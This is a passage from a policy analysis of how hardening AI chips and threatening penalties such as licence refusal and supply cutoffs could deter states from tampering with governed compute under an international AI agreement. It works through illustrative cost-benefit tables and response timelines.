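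China could do little by withholding AI chips, because American developers do not depend on Chinese ones. It could refuse to buy from American companies. Eastland reports that Nvidia still took in $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 by selling weaker chips to the region. But Nvidia has told investors not to count on any revenue from China, so a further boycott would threaten sales the company was already not counting on.

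Rare earths are a stronger threat, as Washington's reversal over the H20 suggests. But restricting them would be a poorly targeted way to stop an AI project, because a shortage of magnets can close car factories within weeks while the chips in American data centres keep running. The United States could also build up a stockpile before it cheated, and it has already begun to develop other sources. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which operates the country's main rare earth mine. China's leverage may therefore weaken in the same way as American leverage over chips.

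Returning to the race would be a weak penalty for the United States if it were far ahead, because in Aarne and Petrie's model a bloc with a large enough lead can gain from the agreement's collapse.

Refusing to renew American operating licences would affect AI development much more directly, but it would require the mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to resist. Without that veto, Beijing would have to rely on rare earths or on sabotage, which carries a much greater danger of war. Beijing would therefore have good reason to insist on examining the chips' design and overseeing their manufacture before accepting any limits itself.

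## How much threat a given degree of hardening requires

Governments that cannot make chips tamper-proof, and cannot be sure that anyone will punish tampering, have to combine some hardening with some threat. In the shorthand for the attacker's choice, tampering stops paying once

*qS* > *pV* − *C*

The right-hand side is the profit the attacker could expect if nobody punished it. The expected penalty, *qS*, has to exceed that profit. If hardening makes the profit negative, governments don't need to threaten punishment.

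### The penalty needed to deter

Suppose a state's attempt to free the fleet of 100,000 governed chips one by one, at a cost of $1 billion, has a 30 per cent chance of producing usable compute. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The required penalty depends heavily on *V*, the value of that compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $30,000 per Nvidia H100, so 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion. A state that could buy unrestricted chips at that price would value the freed fleet at no more than $3 billion. If nobody would sell it such chips, *V* could be far greater. The table's assumed values are $30 billion for a state that expects a large commercial or military advantage and $300 billion for one that expects a decisive lead.

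| *V* | *C* | Expected profit without punishment | Penalty needed if *q* is 0.5 | Penalty needed if *q* is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $1 billion | −$0.1 billion | none | none |
| $30 billion | $1 billion | $8 billion | over $16 billion | over $160 billion |
| $30 billion | $10 billion | −$1 billion | none | none |
| $300 billion | $10 billion | $80 billion | over $160 billion | over $1.6 trillion |

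When *V* is $3 billion, cost alone deters the state, but it exceeds the expected gain from tampering by only $100 million. The most important variable here is *p*, the state's estimate of its chance of success, because tampering would become profitable if *p* were above one in three.

When *V* is $30 billion and *C* is $1 billion, the penalty required depends mostly on *q*, the chance that others catch and punish the state. A group of large economies could probably inflict a loss of $16 billion. A loss of $160 billion would be more than half the Russian reserves that Western governments froze in 2022. Better inspections may not close this gap. If inspectors always detected tampering but governments punished it only one time in 20, *q* would still be 0.05.

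In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules. This is most plausible soon after an agreement, while the worry that produced it is fresh.

Raising *C* to $10 billion, or $100,000 a chip, removes the need for a threat against the same state. If *C* stayed at $1 billion, designers would have to cut *p* from 30 per cent to about 3 per cent to get the same result. A high cost is especially effective against groups with limited budgets. The $1 billion clandestine project that Petrie treats as the main threat to his off-switches could not spend $10 billion, whatever it hoped to gain. A large state could, and Petrie treats a state openly trying to unlock its own chips as a more ambitious threat to defend against.

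At $300 billion, *V* is much larger than the other terms. Doubling *C* from $10 billion to $20 billion would only lower the required *qS* from $80 billion to $70 billion, while halving *p* would lower it to $35 billion. Protections that make the attempt fail, such as self-destruction, are therefore more useful against such a state than protections that only make it expensive. Other governments could also try to reduce *V*, for example by sharing the benefits of advanced AI so that the state has less to gain from a lead of its own.

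Barnett suggests that if governments trusted neither the chips nor the threats, they could, as a last resort, switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. They would also lose the economic benefits of running existing models.

### The penalty after a state has found a flaw

Once a state has found a class break, deterring it from using the flaw requires a larger penalty. In the earlier example, the flaw cost $200 million to find and $50 a chip to exploit. Before the search, with *p* at 0.3 and *V* at $30 billion, the expected profit is about $8.8 billion. After a successful search, the $200 million is already spent, *p* is close to 1, and exploiting the flaw across the fleet costs only another $5 million. The expected profit is now almost $30 billion, so the penalty has to exceed about $60 billion if *q* is 0.5.

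A penalty of $20 billion would deter the search if it also applied to failed searches. But outsiders may not be able to detect a team's search for a firmware flaw until the state uses what it has found. Governments that can punish only the use of a flaw need the larger penalty.

Limiting how much a single flaw is worth can reduce the penalty needed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving AI chips a wide variety of designs, so that an attacker who defeats one can free only a fraction of all chips. If the chips were split equally among five designs, and a flaw's value fell in proportion to the number of chips it affected, a flaw in one design would be worth $6 billion, and a penalty of just over $12 billion would be enough to deter an attacker.

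Manufacturers could also pay more to people who report flaws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that companies rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware vulnerabilities. A state that expected to gain billions from a flaw could easily outbid them.

### Whether a response arrives in time

The shorthand leaves out how long a response takes. Suppose the state needs 90 days to train a model on the freed chips, while other governments need 120 days to detect the tampering and another 120 to establish who did it and decide what to do. Suppose also that operating licences last 30 days and a supply cutoff takes a year to do serious harm.

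| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | A state with a class break has freed its whole fleet |
| 95 | That state finishes training |
| 120 | Other governments detect the tampering |
| 200 | A state working chip by chip has freed its whole fleet |
| 240 | Other governments decide to respond |
| 270 | The last operating licences expire |
| 290 | The state working chip by chip finishes training |
| 605 | A supply cutoff ordered on day 240 does serious harm |

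Against the chip-by-chip attack, licence refusal takes full effect 20 days before training ends. It cannot stop the training run, which uses only freed chips, but it can disable any governed chips the state still depends on. Because the state does not have its new model at that point, it may prefer to stop and negotiate.

A careful violator could eliminate the 20 days by starting the run before its workshops had finished. The planned run needs 9 million chip-days (100,000 chips for 90 days). By day 134 the state would have about 67,000 free chips, which could complete the run in another 134 days, on day 268. If the state could instead add each chip to the run as soon as the workshops freed it, without losing efficiency, it would finish around day 190.

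Licence length also matters. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first firmware on governed chips might expire after a month, so that manufacturers could fix bugs quickly, with longer periods once it had proved stable. If operating licences followed the same pattern and came to last 90 days, refusal would not take full effect until day 330.

Longer training runs would give other governments more time. If the run took 270 days instead of 90, it would end on day 470, 200 days after the licences expired. Governments could not expect much more time than that, since Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

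The supply cutoff takes effect 315 days after the chip-by-chip attacker has finished training. It becomes more damaging with time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, a state that held 20 per cent of it and received no new chips would hold 8 per cent after a year and about 3 per cent after two. This could ruin the state's long-term position in AI, but it would not interrupt a training run.

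With a class break, training ends 25 days before anyone notices the tampering. For licence refusal to take effect by day 95, governments would have to detect the tampering, attribute it and decide to act within 65 days. They could save time by agreeing on the penalty in advance, but they would still have to detect the tampering much sooner.

A response can take less from a violator that has already trained its model. Barnett notes that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. If the violator's remaining chips were disabled, it would still have the model but could not use it as widely.

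### Why deadlines get shorter

An agreement may need faster responses as it gets older. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading state that pauses its AI development while a rival might secretly continue. The leader is safe if it can resume work before the rival catches up. It is exposed for its response time after an alarm or the time left in the pause, whichever is shorter.

Available computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the rival can close the same gap in less time. In the paper's calibrated model, catching up takes 12 months at the start, 8.61 months after a year of compliance and 5.74 months after two years.

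A government that needed 240 days, or about 7.9 months, to detect a violation and decide to resume its own research would be fast enough during an agreement's first year. After two years, the same response time would be more than two months too slow. *Agreements Have a Clock* concludes that longer agreements need response standards that tighten over time, an earlier scheduled restart, or additional safeguards.

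### When a late penalty still deters

A penalty that arrives after training can still deter, because the state can foresee it when deciding whether to tamper. Delay alone weakens the threat only slightly. Suppose the state weighs a loss a year from now at 90 per cent of the same loss today. A penalty on day 605 would then have about 84 per cent of its full weight, so the $16 billion penalty in the example would have to rise to about $19 billion to deter equally well.

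The threat becomes much weaker if success would let the violator escape punishment. Let *e* be the chance that a state that obtains the compute becomes powerful enough to do so. The condition for deterrence is then

*q*(1 − *pe*)*S* > *pV* − *C*

Suppose *V* is $30 billion, *C* is $1 billion and *q* is 0.5. If a successful violator always escapes punishment, the required penalty rises from $16 billion to about $23 billion when *p* is 0.3, and from $52 billion to $520 billion when *p* is 0.9. Late penalties can therefore support strong hardening, because most attempts would fail and leave the violator exposed to punishment. They do little against a state that is almost certain to succeed.

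The probability of escape depends on how much power advanced AI brings. The violator might become too dangerous to confront, or so productive that it no longer needed foreign trade. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma models how a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence could turn into lasting economic dominance. If AI instead develops through many small steps, as Mazarr expects, a violator would probably remain vulnerable to sanctions for years, and *e* would be low.

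A late penalty is also difficult to end. Governments normally offer to lift sanctions if the target reverses what it did, but Barnett points out that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Other governments would therefore have to maintain the penalty indefinitely or lift it without knowing whether the violator had kept a copy. A violator that expected them to tire of the sanctions would take the threat less seriously from the start.

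### How long added cost can keep others out

Hardening that makes a threat unnecessary today may not be enough next year. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), explains why. After one developer has shown that an AI capability is possible, others can usually copy it more cheaply each year, because chips and algorithms improve and know-how spreads. More actors then find the capability worth its price, including some that governments want to keep from having it. The enforcement burden grows with their number and may eventually exceed what governments can sustain, so controls can weaken even if policy stays the same.

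Export controls and restrictions on cloud access raise the cost of acquiring a capability, which delays acquisition for a limited time. They mainly influence actors for whom the capability is barely worth the cost. Likewise, in the chip example, raising *C* from $1 billion to $10 billion changed the decision of a state with *V* at $30 billion but not of one with *V* at $300 billion.

In Sytsma's account, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Governments can keep a regime useful for longer by choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. Licence checks that a few manufacturers build into every chip may scale better than physical inspections, because in Shavit's estimate the number of inspectors grew in proportion to the number of chips.

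The period could be short. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a capability needs 100,000 chips today and each costs $100,000 to free, for a total of $10 billion. A year later, the same capability would need about 33,000 chips and cost $3.3 billion at the slow rate, or about 1,700 chips and $170 million at the fast rate. If it were still worth $30 billion to the attacker and *p* were still 0.3, governments would again need a threat. Even at the slow rate, the penalty would have to exceed $11 billion with *q* at 0.5.

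Hardening should remain useful for longer against a great power trying to overtake its rivals than against an actor that wants a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at a fixed capability from policies aimed at the frontier. A fixed capability may be extremely expensive at first, but it rapidly becomes cheaper and more widely available. The frontier continues to require the largest systems and the most compute, so the great power would still have to free a large fleet of chips from their controls.

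For fixed capabilities, Sytsma would use the time to develop other defences, especially controls on what an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm. An attacker building a biological weapon, for example, might need laboratory equipment and materials, which may remain scarce after the AI model has become easy to obtain.

### The limited period of concentrated production

Sytsma's framework explains why more actors may want to get around the controls. Governments may also lose influence over the chip supply if production does not stay concentrated, as Ansari warns. In 2023 TSMC dominated production of chips with features below 7 nanometres, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers.

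Hardening and punishment both depend on this concentration. If production spread, states could acquire chips without controls. Registries would also be less complete and supply cutoffs would hurt less, so both *q* and *S* would fall for states that still had governed chips.

Suppose *q* is 0.5 and *S* is $20 billion. The expected penalty is then $10 billion, which is enough to deter the state that expects a profit of $8 billion. If *q* and *S* both halved, the expected penalty would fall to $2.5 billion, and *C* would have to rise from $1 billion to more than $6.5 billion to compensate, at a time when governments were losing the power to require better hardware.

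There may not be time to develop and deploy the missing hardware before chip production spreads. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take between five and a half and eight years in total. If work had begun when he published in April 2026, the chips would have become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. He also quotes an assessment that Chinese self-sufficiency in chips is "years if not decades away", so production could spread before the new chips do or long afterward.

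Barnett also considers the concentrated supply chain an asset whose loss would be hard to reverse. He doubts that a way of making advanced chips without today's enormous factories will appear soon, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Existing methods could still spread to more countries, so he recommends that governments allow exports of chipmaking equipment only to places likely to accept future verification. This recommendation could conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that overly strict controls encourage a rival to build its own industry.

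Barnett classes weak deterrence and successful attacks on chip monitoring as reversible. Governments can strengthen a threat or replace a flawed design, although replacing the chips may take years. Regaining control over production would be much harder once many countries could make advanced chips. Barnett sees no clear point at which it would become too late to act, and advises governments to act before they have proof that the opportunity is closing.
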